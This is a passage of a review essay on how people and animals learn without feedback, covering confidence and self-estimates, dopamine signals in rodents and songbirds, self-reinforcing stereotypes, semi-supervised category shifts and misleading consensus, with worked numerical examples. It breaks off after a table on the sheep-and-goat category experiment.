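People without feedback don't become more confident in every sense. *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* (Rouault, Dayan and Fleming, 2019) studied how people judge their performance over a series of decisions. In the first of three online experiments, 29 people judged which of two boxes held more dots. Each block mixed two tasks, marked by different colours. Each task was either easy or hard, and either gave feedback after every answer or gave none. At the end of each block, people chose the task they thought they were better at, and their bonus depended on how well they then did at it.

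People got about 85% right on easy tasks and 67% on hard ones, with or without feedback. But they rated their performance lower on the tasks without feedback and chose those tasks less often. When choosing between an easy task without feedback and a hard task with feedback, they chose the hard one about 64% of the time, although they were worse at it. Rouault and colleagues describe this as underestimating performance, but people's estimates were low compared with those in the feedback condition, not necessarily compared with their true scores.

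The researchers consider it unlikely that people simply prefer tasks that tell them how they are doing, because feedback made a large difference when both tasks were easy and only a small one when both were hard, even though it was equally informative in both cases. People might also avoid betting on a task they are unsure about, but that would not explain why they rated it lower.

In the third experiment, 46 people also rated their confidence in each answer when there was no feedback. The difference in average confidence between two tasks predicted which task they chose at the end, while the differences in accuracy and speed did not improve the prediction. People seem to build their overall self-estimates from their confidence in single answers. If so, it is puzzling that confidence in single answers can rise without feedback while overall estimates stay low.

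The two studies made different comparisons, which partly explains their different results. Ptasczynski and colleagues followed confidence over time, after people had learned with feedback. Rouault and colleagues compared tasks with feedback to tasks without it. Someone's confidence can rise after feedback stops, yet she may still rate her performance lower than she would have with feedback.

People also judge single answers differently from a whole test. *The confidence-frequency effect* reports that people's confidence in single answers is mostly higher than their estimate for the whole test implies. For example, a student may feel sure of most of her answers and still expect a mediocre mark. Cavalan, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2023), in *From local to global estimations of confidence in perceptual decisions*, found the same pattern in perception and showed that errors in calculating the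 total do not explain it. They conclude that overall confidence depends on confidence in single choices but can partly diverge from it.

People may also trust their own confidence less than they trust feedback. As an invented example, suppose someone expects to get 60% right before she starts. If feedback then shows that she got 80% right, and she gives it a weight of 0.8, her estimate becomes 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 80 = 76%. Without feedback, she has only her average confidence, which is also 80%. If she gives that a weight of 0.4, her estimate becomes 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 80 = 68%. Even if her confidence then rises to 90%, her estimate reaches only 72%. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but the example shows that the two findings are compatible.

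*Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* (Katyal, Huys and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that people can discount their own confidence. In two experiments with 230 and 278 people, moments of high confidence raised overall self-estimates less in those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression, although feedback still affected them normally. People also thought they had done better when they received feedback mostly on correct answers than when they received it mostly on errors, even though their accuracy was the same and their confidence in single answers barely changed in either experiment.

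The gap between single-choice confidence and overall confidence may not last. In *Bidirectional Interactions between Local and Global Confidence*, Van Marcke, Braem and Desender (2025) told 40 people during training that they were among the best or the worst at a task, regardless of their real performance. In later trials without this feedback, people's overall confidence depended most on their confidence ratings for the previous ten choices, especially the latest ones. Overall confidence also affected how confident they felt about the next choices. The researchers modelled overall confidence as a running average of single-choice confidence. In such a model, a sustained rise in single-choice confidence would eventually raise overall confidence too, even if the person was not getting more answers right.

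## Do animals use confidence as a teaching signal?

Animals can't rate their confidence, so researchers infer it from what an animal is willing to give up. One method is to offer an opt-out. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes an experiment in which Kiani and Shadlen had monkeys judge the direction of ambiguous moving dots by looking at one of two targets. Correct answers earned a reward, but on some trials the monkeys could instead look at a third target for a smaller, certain reward, which makes sense only if the monkey doubts its answer.

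Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, point out two weaknesses of opt-out tests. An animal might opt out because its attention or motivation has lapsed, without judging its answer. An animal that opts out also gives no answer, so researchers can't compare its confidence with its accuracy on that trial.

In 2008, Adam Kepecs, Zachary Mainen and colleagues avoided the second problem by letting rats reconsider after they had answered. As Medical Xpress reported in *Study shows that laboratory rats calculate confidence to make decisions* (2008), the rats smelled a mixture of two chemicals and indicated which was stronger. They got a small reward, after a delay, only if they were right. The researchers then made the delay much longer and let the rats stop waiting and start a new trial. The rats did this more often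 when they had reason to be uncertain.

Neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired much more after difficult choices than after easy ones. *Behavior and modality general representation of confidence* later found that single neurons there track confidence whether a rat is judging a smell or a sound.

### How long a rat will wait

Abandoning a trial is a yes-or-no decision, so in 2014 Lak and colleagues instead measured how long ten rats would wait for water after answering. The water came 0.5 to 8 seconds after a right answer. Nothing told the rats when they were wrong, so after an error they waited until they gave up. The researchers also withheld the water after 10–15% of right answers, to measure how long the rats would wait when they were right.

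The longer a rat waits without getting water, the less likely it is that its answer was right. The best time to leave depends on its initial confidence and on how much water it could earn by moving on:

best waiting time = average delay × ln[confidence ÷ (1 − confidence) × (1 − k) ÷ k]

Here k is the average delay multiplied by the number of rewards the rat usually earns per second. If the average delay is 1.5 seconds and the rat usually earns one reward every 7.5 seconds, k is 0.2, and the rat should leave once the chance that it was right has fallen to 20%. A rat that starts out 90% sure should wait 5.4 seconds, and one that starts out 60% sure, 2.7 seconds.

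The rats' behaviour fitted this account well. Their accuracy rose from chance on the shortest waits to nearly perfect on the longest. Easier mixtures made them wait longer after right answers but less time after wrong ones, so they weren't just reacting to how hard the smell was to classify. Confidence should follow this pattern, because a rat usually gets an easy mixture wrong only when its impression of the smell falls just on the wrong side of the boundary, which leaves it unsure.

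The researchers then used a drug to silence the orbitofrontal cortex in four rats. The rats judged smells as accurately as before and waited as long on average, but their metacognitive sensitivity fell, because they now waited less after right answers and longer after wrong ones.

### How confidence changes learning from a reward

A rat that uses confidence to decide how long to wait for a reward might not use it to learn. The evidence on learning comes mostly from dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Belief in Choice Accuracy during a Perceptual Decision*, Lak, Nomoto and colleagues (2017) recorded these neurons in monkeys making difficult perceptual judgments. The neurons' activity reflected both the size of the reward and the monkey's confidence of getting it. Even among trials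 with the same stimulus, the activity predicted whether the monkey would be right.

This activity appeared a fraction of a second before the monkeys chose. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that Kepecs, who worked on the study, was surprised by the timing and planned to investigate whether the neurons influence the decision.

Lak, Okun and colleagues (2020) tested this in mice in *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*. A striped patch appeared on the left or the right, sometimes clear and sometimes faint, and the mouse turned a wheel to show where it was. The mouse received water for a correct choice and heard a burst of noise after a wrong one. Correct choices on one side earned twice as much water, and the side with the larger reward switched every 50 to 350 trials.

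In their model, the mouse predicts its reward by multiplying its confidence by the value it has learned for the chosen side:

prediction error = reward − confidence × learned value

The learned value then moves by a fraction of this error. Confidence affects learning very differently here than in the models of people learning without feedback. The table compares the two effects for a side with a learned value of 1, where a right answer earns a reward of 1 and the learner's expected confidence is 0.75.

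| Learning signal | Confidence 0.60 | Confidence 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence prediction error, no feedback | 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15 | 0.95 − 0.75 = +0.20 |
| Reward prediction error, right answer | 1 − 0.60 = +0.40 | 1 − 0.95 = +0.05 |
| Reward prediction error, wrong answer | 0 − 0.60 = −0.60 | 0 − 0.95 = −0.95 |

Without feedback, high confidence strengthens a choice. When a reward follows, high confidence leaves little to learn, because the mouse already expected the reward.

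The mice behaved as the reward model predicts. After earning water for a hard choice, they were more likely to choose the same side again (p = 0.01), but earning water for an easy choice had no such effect (p = 0.56). They earned less water because of this habit, since the patches appeared in random order. Lak and colleagues suggest that the habit might be useful in nature, where what an animal sees often resembles what it saw a moment ago.

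In five mice, dopamine activity at the time of the reward closely followed the model's prediction error (R² = 0.97). The same amount of water produced a larger response after a hard choice than after an easy one. The larger the response, the more likely the mouse was to repeat its choice.

The researchers then used light to switch neurons on or off. Extra dopamine activity when the patch appeared changed neither the current choice nor later learning, so the early signal doesn't seem to influence the decision in this task. Changing dopamine activity when the water arrived did affect later choices. Extra activity made the mice more likely to choose the same side again, as if the reward had been larger, and suppression made them less likely to, as if it had been smaller.

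Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex before the reward did not significantly change the mice's current choice (p = 0.84), but they learned more from the reward that followed (p = 0.01). The model can explain this if the region supplies the reward prediction, because silencing it would then lower the prediction and make the same water reward more surprising.

These manipulations provide stronger causal evidence than brain scans of people can, but none of them changed confidence alone. Extra dopamine acts like a bigger reward, and silencing the prefrontal cortex lowers a prediction that depends on both confidence and the amount of water.

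### Is it really confidence?

In *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low*, Lak, Hueske and colleagues (2020) analyzed six datasets from rats, mice and humans judging smells, sounds or images. In all six, a success on a hard trial biased the next choice more than a success on an easy one. The effect varied between individuals, and a few showed the reverse. There was no consistent pattern after errors.

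One possible explanation is that animals temporarily favour one side. A rat that currently favours the left will get more of the hard left trials right and will also tend to go left on the next trial, even if it has learned nothing from the reward. To allow for this, Lak and colleagues subtracted the bias already present on the trial before the reward. A clear effect remained in the rats judging smells (p = 0.003).

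A harder problem is that these studies inferred confidence from the difficulty of the trial. In *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox*, people rated their confidence, and they repeated confident choices more often, not less. The evidence on one trial also biased their next choice away from the option it favored. If stronger evidence causes a stronger bias, people would repeat a choice less often after easy trials whatever their confidence, and the results would look much like those of Lak and colleagues.

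However, a sensory after-effect can't easily explain what happened when rats switched between senses. After a rat judged a hard sound correctly, its next judgment of a smell also shifted (p = 0.008), and success on a hard smell shifted its next judgment of a sound (p = 0.01). An after-effect of hearing a sound shouldn't change how a rat judges a smell. The rats seem instead to have changed how much they valued going left or right.

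The main limit of this work as evidence about learning without feedback is that the animals kept receiving rewards. Their confidence adjusted how much they learned from a reward but did not replace it. If the water stopped and a mouse counted each missing drop as a reward of zero, the equation predicts that its most confident choices would weaken the most, whereas self-reinforcement would strengthen them.

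Newer studies support the general idea that dopamine depends on an animal's beliefs, but they also use rewards. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) discusses an experiment by Qian, Burrell and colleagues in which dopamine responses depended on what animals believed was happening in the task. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* reports similar results in mice choosing between two options whose payoffs switched at random.

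### Songbirds practise without a reward

Young male zebra finches come closer to learning without feedback. Each memorises the song of an adult male tutor, then practises until it can reproduce the song, though nobody rewards its better attempts.

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in zebra finches while playing sounds that made some of the birds' syllables seem distorted. The neurons' activity fell after a distorted syllable and rose at the exact moment when the bird could have expected a distortion but heard none.

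The neurons' response also depended on how often a syllable had been distorted before. The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) describes an experiment in which the researchers distorted one syllable 50% of the time and another 20%. The neurons responded more strongly to a clean version of the first syllable than to a clean version of the second. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, a bird should expect 0.5 from the first syllable and 0.8 from the second, so a clean version exceeds that expectation by 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

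The bird compares the sound it hears with an internal target, the song it is trying to produce. This is the same subtraction as in the confidence prediction error, but it evaluates the bird's song rather than its confidence. A violinist can be completely sure that she has just played a wrong note, so her confidence and her error are both high. Repeating the wrong note may make it feel more natural, but doesn't bring it closer to the target.

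The song signal also seems to be separate from ordinary reward. According to *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in this part of the midbrain connect to the song system, and these are the ones that respond to errors in the song. Bursts of noise can make a bird change the pitch of a syllable, yet the same noise can attract the bird to the place where it hears it.

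Altering dopamine changes what birds learn to sing. Kasdin, Duffy and Gadagkar (2025) describe earlier experiments in which researchers activated dopamine connections in the song system whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch. The bird then raised the pitch of that syllable. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that young zebra finches copied their tutors poorly after losing dopamine in the same area.

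Experiments that remove dopamine are harder to interpret, though. In adult Bengalese finches, damage to the dopamine connections impaired the birds' ability to correct errors, but it also lowered the pitch of their song regardless of what they heard. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* suggests that dopamine may also affect how much effort a bird makes.

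Birds have to learn their tutor's song before they can use it as a target. *Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte et al., 2025) simulated one way they could do this. A circuit in the hearing system learned to cancel out the tutor's song, using timing signals from the areas that control singing. After training, the circuit's activity stayed fairly low when the bird's song matched the tutor's and rose when it didn't, so this activity could serve as an error signal. The signal was enough to train a simple program to copy real birds' songs.

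Gong and colleagues compared four versions of the circuit with recordings from adult finches. The version that matched best learned by changing its connections to and from inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons. If the proposal is right, a young finch can practise without feedback because its tutor has already given it the correct answer.

### When unrewarded exposure helps rodents

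Rodents can benefit from unrewarded experience even without a target to copy. In pre-exposure experiments, they encounter stimuli without supervision before learning to respond to them. Bröker and colleagues report that this helps most when the stimuli are hard to tell apart. Pre-exposure can slow later learning if the stimuli are easy to distinguish.

People, by contrast, benefit more when the stimuli are easy. This fits Bröker and colleagues' view of self-reinforcement, because predictions about easy stimuli are usually right. The rodent results are hard to reconcile with this view, and the researchers list them among the findings that need further attention.

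Two processes could explain the results in rodents. Exposure may sharpen an animal's perception of the differences between stimuli, which helps most when the differences are small. It may also cause latent inhibition, in which an animal becomes slower to link a familiar stimulus with a response. If two smells are already easy to tell apart, sharper perception helps little, but latent inhibition still slows learning.

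People may avoid this disadvantage because they know they are in an experiment and pay closer attention. Some evidence for this comes from rats. Their pre-exposure effects reversed when researchers used pleasant or unpleasant stimuli, which probably hold their attention better.

Neither process requires confidence. An animal that is only exposed to smells has not given an answer it could be sure or unsure of, so these experiments don't directly test whether animals learn from confidence. They do show that an animal can learn something useful about hard stimuli before it can classify them correctly. In mice, mixing unsupervised trials with supervised ones seems to work better than giving all the exposure first, and Bröker and colleagues suggest that attention may also play a part.

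## When does learning without feedback strengthen false beliefs?

The women in Guggenmos and colleagues' experiment practised on clear patches before they saw faint ones, so their confident answers were usually right. In everyday life, people often start from a wrong assumption and then act in a way that keeps them from discovering it is wrong. *Untested assumptions perpetuate stereotyping* (Cox, Xie and Devine, 2022) gives the example of a woman who assumes that a fashionable man is gay and so never asks him on a date.

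Cox and colleagues predicted that people would become more likely to make an untested assumption again, even though it gives them no new evidence.

### Stereotypes that nobody confirms

In their first experiment, 469 students looked at 30 social media profiles that the researchers had invented and judged whether each man was gay or straight. Some men liked shopping and fashion, some liked sports, and a few had only neutral interests. An answer counted as stereotyped if the student judged a man who liked shopping to be gay or a man who liked sports to be straight.

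The first 20 profiles were for training. During training, one group got no feedback, a second got feedback that confirmed the stereotype for 66–75% of the men with shopping or sports interests, and a third got feedback that contradicted it just as often. Nobody got feedback on the last 10 profiles, which served as the test. Another 682 students took part in a nearly identical second experiment. The table shows the share of stereotyped answers in training and in the test. The effect size d measures the change relative to how much people differ from one another. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

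| Feedback during training | First experiment | d | Second experiment | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly confirmed stereotypes | 64% → 73% | 0.53 | 66% → 75% | 0.52 |
| None | 65% → 69% | 0.26 | 67% → 70% | 0.18 |
| Mostly contradicted stereotypes | 63% → 64% | 0.04 | 63% → 61% | −0.11 |

Students who got no feedback stereotyped more as the experiment went on, as did students whose feedback confirmed their stereotypes. The increase was statistically significant in both experiments (p = 0.009 and p = 0.027) but small, at about one extra stereotyped answer in every 25 to 33. In the first experiment, the two groups' test scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.126). In the second, larger experiment, the group without feedback stereotyped significantly less than the confirmed group (p = 0.004). Getting no feedback therefore seems to have a similar but weaker effect than confirmation.

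The second experiment also fixed a flaw in the first, where students who got feedback saw each profile for five seconds longer than those who did not. In the second, every profile stayed on the screen, and students without feedback saw a message repeating the answer they had chosen. That message might have strengthened their answers a little, but it can't explain the increase in the first experiment, which didn't use one.

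The profiles were invented, so these answers were neither right nor wrong. The experiments show that people relied more on a stereotype, which strengthens a false belief only if the stereotype is a poor guide. Cox's earlier research suggests that it is. *Stereotypes can be self-reinforcing, stubborn even without any supporting evidence* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2022) reports that he had found that "gaydar", people's supposed ability to sense who is gay, doesn't work.

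Cox and colleagues explain the results with Hebbian learning, which could also account for some perceptual learning. Seeing a man who likes shopping activates the idea "gay", and this strengthens the link between the two even if the man is straight. Feedback then adds its own effect. The researchers illustrate this with placeholder numbers:

| What happens after the assumption | Effect of assuming | Effect of feedback | Total |
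| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback confirms it | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| No feedback | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Feedback contradicts it | +1 | −2 | −1 |

With these numbers, one confirmation cancels out three contradictions. The third group got between two and three contradictions for every confirmation, which would explain why its stereotyping hardly changed. Order matters in this account because the assumption strengthens the link before the person sees the contradiction. In other studies, people saw examples that went against a stereotype without having to guess first, and their automatic biases weakened.

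Neither experiment measured confidence, so the results don't show that confidence drove the change. Repetition alone could explain it. Cox compares stereotyping to a child rehearsing multiplication tables and calls it "another form of mental practice". A confidence account predicts more specifically that assumptions people feel unusually sure of should grow stronger and hesitant ones should weaken. Testing this would require a confidence rating for every profile.

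The students might also have changed their strategy on purpose. Judging 20 strangers from a few interests is tedious, and some students may have noticed that going by shopping and sports made it easier. Cox and colleagues prefer their own explanation but acknowledge that they can't rule out this one, which one of the journal's reviewers raised.

### Remembering feedback that never came

People might also come to trust an untested assumption because they misremember it as confirmed. In a third experiment, Cox and colleagues gave 289 students a random mix of confirming feedback, contradicting feedback and no feedback. In a surprise memory test, the students then saw the profiles again and reported what they had been told about each man.

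For profiles without feedback, students correctly remembered getting none 49% of the time. They said they couldn't remember 19% of the time, and in the remaining 32% they reported feedback they had never received. Among the 272 students who made this mistake at least once, the imagined feedback agreed with their own earlier answer 69% of the time on average, compared with about half the time if the errors had been random.

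These students may simply have stereotyped the men a second time. To check, the researchers counted how often the imagined feedback matched the stereotype, regardless of the student's earlier answer. It matched the stereotype 61% of the time, significantly less often than it matched the earlier answer (p < 0.001), so the students' earlier answers predicted their false memories better than the stereotype did.

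This is still not clear proof that people remembered being confirmed. Each profile also had a photograph, and a student might have thought that a particular man looked straight whatever his interests. If she later forgot whether she had received feedback and guessed from the same photograph, she would probably give the same answer again, which would look like a false memory of confirmation. The researchers could check this by having a separate group judge every profile twice. If that group also gave the same answer about 69% of the time, false memories would not be needed to explain the result.

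This experiment did not measure confidence either. But if people do form these false memories, untested assumptions would be harder to correct, because people would believe they had evidence for them.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

A recruiter finds out how well the applicants she hires do their jobs but never finds out how those she rejects would have done. *Living and Learning* (Elwin, 2013) discusses this problem and suggests that people's beliefs depend on the cases they have experienced, and that people can't correct for how those cases were selected, even when their own decisions selected them.

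In *Constructivist Coding* (2007), Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist proposed that when people never see an outcome, they store in memory the one they think most likely. If the recruiter rejects an applicant because she expects him to do badly, she would then remember him as a bad applicant, as if she had seen him do badly.

Henriksson, Elwin and Juslin (2010) tested this idea in *What Is Coded into Memory in the Absence of Outcome Feedback?* They used a model in which people judge each new case by its similarity to remembered ones, and compared assumptions about what people remember after a trial without feedback. Three experiments supported the assumption that people store the outcome they inferred.

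Storing predictions as outcomes can make later estimates more or less accurate. Suppose a recruiter hires 20 of 100 applicants and 14 of them turn out well. She could estimate the share of good applicants from these 20 alone, or she could include the 80 she rejected and assume they were all bad. The table compares the two estimates when 8 of the rejected applicants were good and when 36 were.

| Good applicants she rejected | True share of good applicants | Estimate from those she hired | Estimate that counts everyone she rejected as bad |
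| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 of 80 | 22% | 70% | 14% |
| 36 of 80 | 50% | 70% | 14% |

The first recruiter does much better by filling in the missing outcomes, because most of her predictions were right. The second does worse, and she can't tell, because her memories are the same as the first recruiter's. If the second recruiter now believes that only 14% of applicants are good, she may hire even fewer, and so see less of the evidence that could correct her.

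In the 2007 experiments, selective feedback did not make people's decisions worse. This result fits the first row of the table and shows that learning from one's own predictions isn't always a mistake. People who ignored everything they couldn't verify would often have a more distorted view.

The evidence for constructivist coding comes from people's judgments, not their confidence ratings, and the hypothesis makes no use of confidence. If people store only the most likely outcome, the recruiter remembers an applicant she was 51% sure about in the same form as one she was 99% sure about, and loses the doubt that could have kept her from trusting her weak guesses. Learning from a confidence prediction error would differ greatly between the two cases.

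### Losing a correct rule

In the studies so far, people became more attached to what they already believed, but learning without feedback can also replace a correct belief with a false one. In *Can semi-supervised learning explain incorrect beliefs about categories?*, Kalish, Rogers and colleagues (2011) ran three experiments with 88 college-age people. In a short first phase, people learned to sort objects that varied along a single dimension, and were told the right category each time. They then sorted many new objects without feedback.

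In all three experiments, the unlabelled objects changed where people drew the boundary between the categories. The boundary moved towards the middle of the range of unlabelled objects, and towards the gap between clusters if those objects formed two clusters. The unlabelled objects also changed which objects people considered most typical of each category and how they remembered the labelled objects.

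*Semi-supervised learning* is learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples. An invented example shows how it can move the boundary between two categories. Suppose a teacher shows a learner an object of size 40, labelled A, and one of size 60, labelled B. The learner concludes that the boundary is at 50. She then sees unlabelled objects of sizes 40, 45, 52, 59, 75, 80, 85 and 90. She labels them herself, averages the sizes in each category, puts the new boundary halfway between the averages, and repeats these steps with the new boundary.

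| Round | Objects she calls A | Objects she calls B | Average A | Average B | New boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40, 45 | 52, 59, 75, 80, 85, 90 | 42.5 | 73.5 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 40, 45, 52 | 59, 75, 80, 85, 90 | 45.7 | 77.8 | 61.7 |
| 3 | 40, 45, 52, 59 | 75, 80, 85, 90 | 49.0 | 82.5 | 65.8 |

After the third round, the boundary settles in the gap between 59 and 75. She would call an object of size 60 an A, although the teacher told her it was a B. *What causes category-shifting in human semi-supervised learning?* (Gibson, Rogers and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar result from a 2012 experiment, in which most participants ended up misclassifying the object they had been taught. It also reports that people in the 2011 experiments gave up a completely accurate rule.

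Moving the boundary is sometimes reasonable. Natural categories, such as cats and dogs, often have gaps between them, so a gap in the unlabelled objects can help show where the real boundary lies. Gibson and colleagues note that combining labelled and unlabelled examples often produces more accurate categories than using labelled examples alone. But the gap is misleading when the true boundary lies elsewhere. For example, if a medical guideline defines high blood pressure as anything above a certain number, that number stays the same even if a doctor's patients happen to cluster on either side of a different one.

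A simpler explanation for the shift is that people may remember one feature of the labelled examples, such as half of them being A, and move the boundary to preserve it. To test this, Gibson and colleagues had 49 students sort 50 striped patches with feedback and then 300 without it. They chose the patches so that the competing explanations predicted different boundaries. For example, about three-quarters of the labelled patches came from the first category, compared with about a quarter of the unlabelled ones.

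The model that fit best on average assumed that students revise everything about the categories, including their averages, spreads and relative frequencies. It matched about 70% of the students' last 100 answers and fit 71% of the students better than any other model did. It performed significantly better than every other model except one, which kept the ratio between the two categories' spreads fixed. The best-fitting model works much like the example in the table, except that it gives each object a probability of belonging to each category instead of a definite label.

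Those probabilities resemble confidence, but they are part of the model. Gibson and colleagues recorded only how students sorted the patches, and Kalish and colleagues report changes in boundaries, typical objects and memory, not confidence. Repeating one's answers can't alone explain these results very well, because if every answer only strengthened the existing rule, the boundary would have stayed where it was. People must also have learned how the new objects were distributed.

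The effect doesn't always occur. Gibson and colleagues cite studies from 2009 and 2012 in which unlabelled examples made no difference. They also cite evidence that the order of the examples matters and that young children are more easily influenced than adults.

In their third experiment, Kalish and colleagues gave participants very different training, then similar experience without feedback. Participants ended up agreeing closely about the boundary and about which objects were typical. The invented example shows why, because the same procedure would also have ended at 65.8 if the teacher had taught a boundary of 78. Two people who compared answers afterwards might take their agreement as a sign that they were right, even though it came from the unlabelled objects and both had moved away from what they were taught.

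### Surest when wrong

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) did measure confidence in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of texts, plus three pairs that checked whether they were paying attention. Each text was about 100 words long. A person had written one text in each pair, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had written the other. Participants judged which text was human and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. About half of them learned after each pair whether they had been right, and the rest found out at the end.

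People without feedback got 55.4% right, only slightly better than chance, compared with 65.1% for those with feedback. The two groups were about equally confident, with averages of 4.3 and 4.2. But without feedback, more confident answers were less likely to be right. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 13% (p = 0.005), after adjusting for the other measured variables. When people in this group reported the highest confidence, they were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance. In the feedback group, confident answers tended to be more accurate, but the trend was not statistically significant in a similar analysis (p = 0.086).

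Part of the reason seems to be a mistaken idea of how AI writes. Participants found the AI's text easier to read in about 70% of the pairs, but they tended to assume the easier text was written by a human. Their odds of being right were about eight times higher when they found the human text easier if they had no feedback, but only about three times higher if they had feedback. People without feedback also seemed to expect AI to write in a static, formal style, and they did better when the AI's text fitted this expectation.

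Learning from confidence should do harm in this situation. Suppose a participant usually rates her confidence at 4 but gives a 7 to a wrong answer because the human-looking text was easy to read. Her confidence prediction error is +3, so she would probably rely more on readability next time. The answers she doubted, which were more often right, would influence her less.

However, the experiment did not find this. Without feedback, accuracy did not change significantly from the first pair to the last (p = 0.275). The experiment may have been too short to detect a change, since the estimates are also compatible with a fall of ten percentage points or more. The result therefore shows that confidence can be misleading, but not that people made their beliefs worse by learning from it. In the feedback group, accuracy improved over the session (p < 0.001).

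### Why popular mistakes feel right

People tend to be more confident in the answer that most people give, whether or not it is true. The psychologist Asher Koriat calls this the consensuality principle. For *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), he gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and compared their confidence with the answers that other people chose. On most questions, the majority was right, and people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. But on questions that most people got wrong, those who answered incorrectly were more confident. This suggests that confidence doesn't come directly from knowing the answer.

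In Koriat's later model, everyone draws on a largely shared pool of facts, associations and impressions. A person samples a few of these, chooses the answer that most of them support, and feels more confident the more they agree. If most of the pool supports the wrong answer, most people will choose it, even without knowing what others think. They will also feel more confident than people who choose the right answer, because more of what they sample agrees.

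Suppose people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. The answer is Canberra, but many people know far more about Sydney. They may think of its opera house, its harbour or the 2000 Olympics, which make it seem important enough to be the capital. Suppose also that 70% of the considerations in the shared pool favour Sydney, and each person thinks of five at random. The table shows how many people would give each answer, depending on how far their five considerations agree.

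| Considerations that support the chosen answer | People who answer Sydney | People who answer Canberra | Share of these people who are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 31% | 13% | 30% |
| 4 of 5 | 36% | 3% | 7% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.2% | 1% |

Altogether, 84% of people would answer Sydney. Those whose considerations all agree would be the most confident, and almost all of them would be wrong. The opposite happens when most considerations favour the right answer, as they might for the question of whether the capital of Portugal is Lisbon or Porto. If 70% of considerations favoured Lisbon, the share of right answers would rise from 70% to 93% and then 99% as more of a person's considerations agreed. Someone who answers Sydney and someone who answers Lisbon can therefore have equally good grounds for confidence, as far as either can tell.

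Asking oneself the question again doesn't help. If a person thinks of five new considerations each time, she will answer Sydney on 84% of her attempts. If she tries five times and takes her most frequent answer, she will choose Sydney 97% of the time. Taking the most frequent answer makes her answer more stable but not more accurate. The same could happen when developers train a language model to prefer its own most frequent answer. Similarly, Koriat found that when people judged the same items several times, they were more confident in the answer they chose more often.

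The results on AI-written text fit this account. If most people believe that readable text is human, they should agree with one another and feel confident on the pairs where the AI's text is especially readable. Milička and colleagues did not test this, which would require measuring how much people agreed on each pair.

Koriat measured confidence but not learning, so his results don't show that people become more attached to popular mistakes over time. Cox and colleagues found that people become more attached to stereotypes over time, but didn't measure confidence. An experiment could combine the two by asking people the same misleading questions several times without feedback and recording their confidence each time. If people learn from their own confidence, the answers they were surest of at first should become the hardest to change, even among answers they had given equally often.

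Trusting the more confident of two people can also reduce accuracy when a question is misleading. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat paired people's answers without letting them talk, and took the more confident person's answer. This improved accuracy on questions that most people got right but reduced it on questions that most people got wrong, where the less confident person's answer was more likely to be correct.

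## Which conditions separated improvement from entrenchment?

People who practise judging faint patches without feedback get better at it, while people who guess which strangers are gay without feedback come to rely more on stereotypes. Bröker and colleagues argue that self-reinforcement produces both results. In their example, most people tell sheep from goats by the wool, although some goats are woolly. The tail is a better guide, because goats point theirs up and sheep can't. Someone who goes by the wool will call a woolly goat a sheep and, if nobody corrects her, become more likely to repeat the mistake, while someone who looks at the tail will get the same goat right and become more likely to use the tail again.

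In this account, practice without feedback strengthens whatever a learner already does. Whether that helps depends on representation-to-task alignment, which is how well the learner's existing view of the material supports right answers in the task. If the alignment is poor, learners need outside feedback to change what they do.

Bröker and colleagues find this pattern in several kinds of learning. Practice without feedback tends to help people with easy perceptual tasks but not with hard ones. People can often sort objects into categories without feedback if the categories are compact and far apart. Adults usually don't learn to tell unfamiliar foreign speech sounds apart by listening alone, but they can if somebody exaggerates the difference or gives them enough feedback.

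This evidence is mostly indirect, as Bröker and colleagues acknowledge. Because researchers rarely measure how a learner sees the material, Bröker and colleagues treat high accuracy and easy tasks as signs of good alignment. The claim that people improve when they are aligned then risks being circular, since they count as aligned because they were already doing well. A better test would need to measure what learners pay attention to.

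### The same practice, opposite results

Bröker, Love and Dayan (2022), in *When unsupervised training benefits category learning*, built an artificial version of the sheep-and-goat problem. People saw computer-drawn objects for a fifth of a second each and sorted them into two categories. The shape of an object's body stood out, but four small appendages determined its category. In each block of 16 objects, the body suggested the right answer for 10 and the wrong answer for 6. Like woolly goats, those 6 would be misclassified by anyone who went by the body, so people's answers to them showed which feature they were using.

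In a preliminary study without feedback, 10 of 14 people sorted by the body and one sorted by the appendages. In the main experiment, the researchers analysed 156 people, who got feedback for three blocks and then none for seven. By the end, 27% were sorting by the appendages, 27% were sorting by the body, and the rest showed no clear pattern. The table shows how each group's accuracy on the telltale objects changed between the last block with feedback and the ninth block.

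| How people sorted by the end | Improved | Did not change | Got worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the appendages (aligned) | 60% | 21% | 19% |
| By the body (misaligned) | 21% | 24% | 55% |
| No clear pattern | 38% | 24% | 38% |

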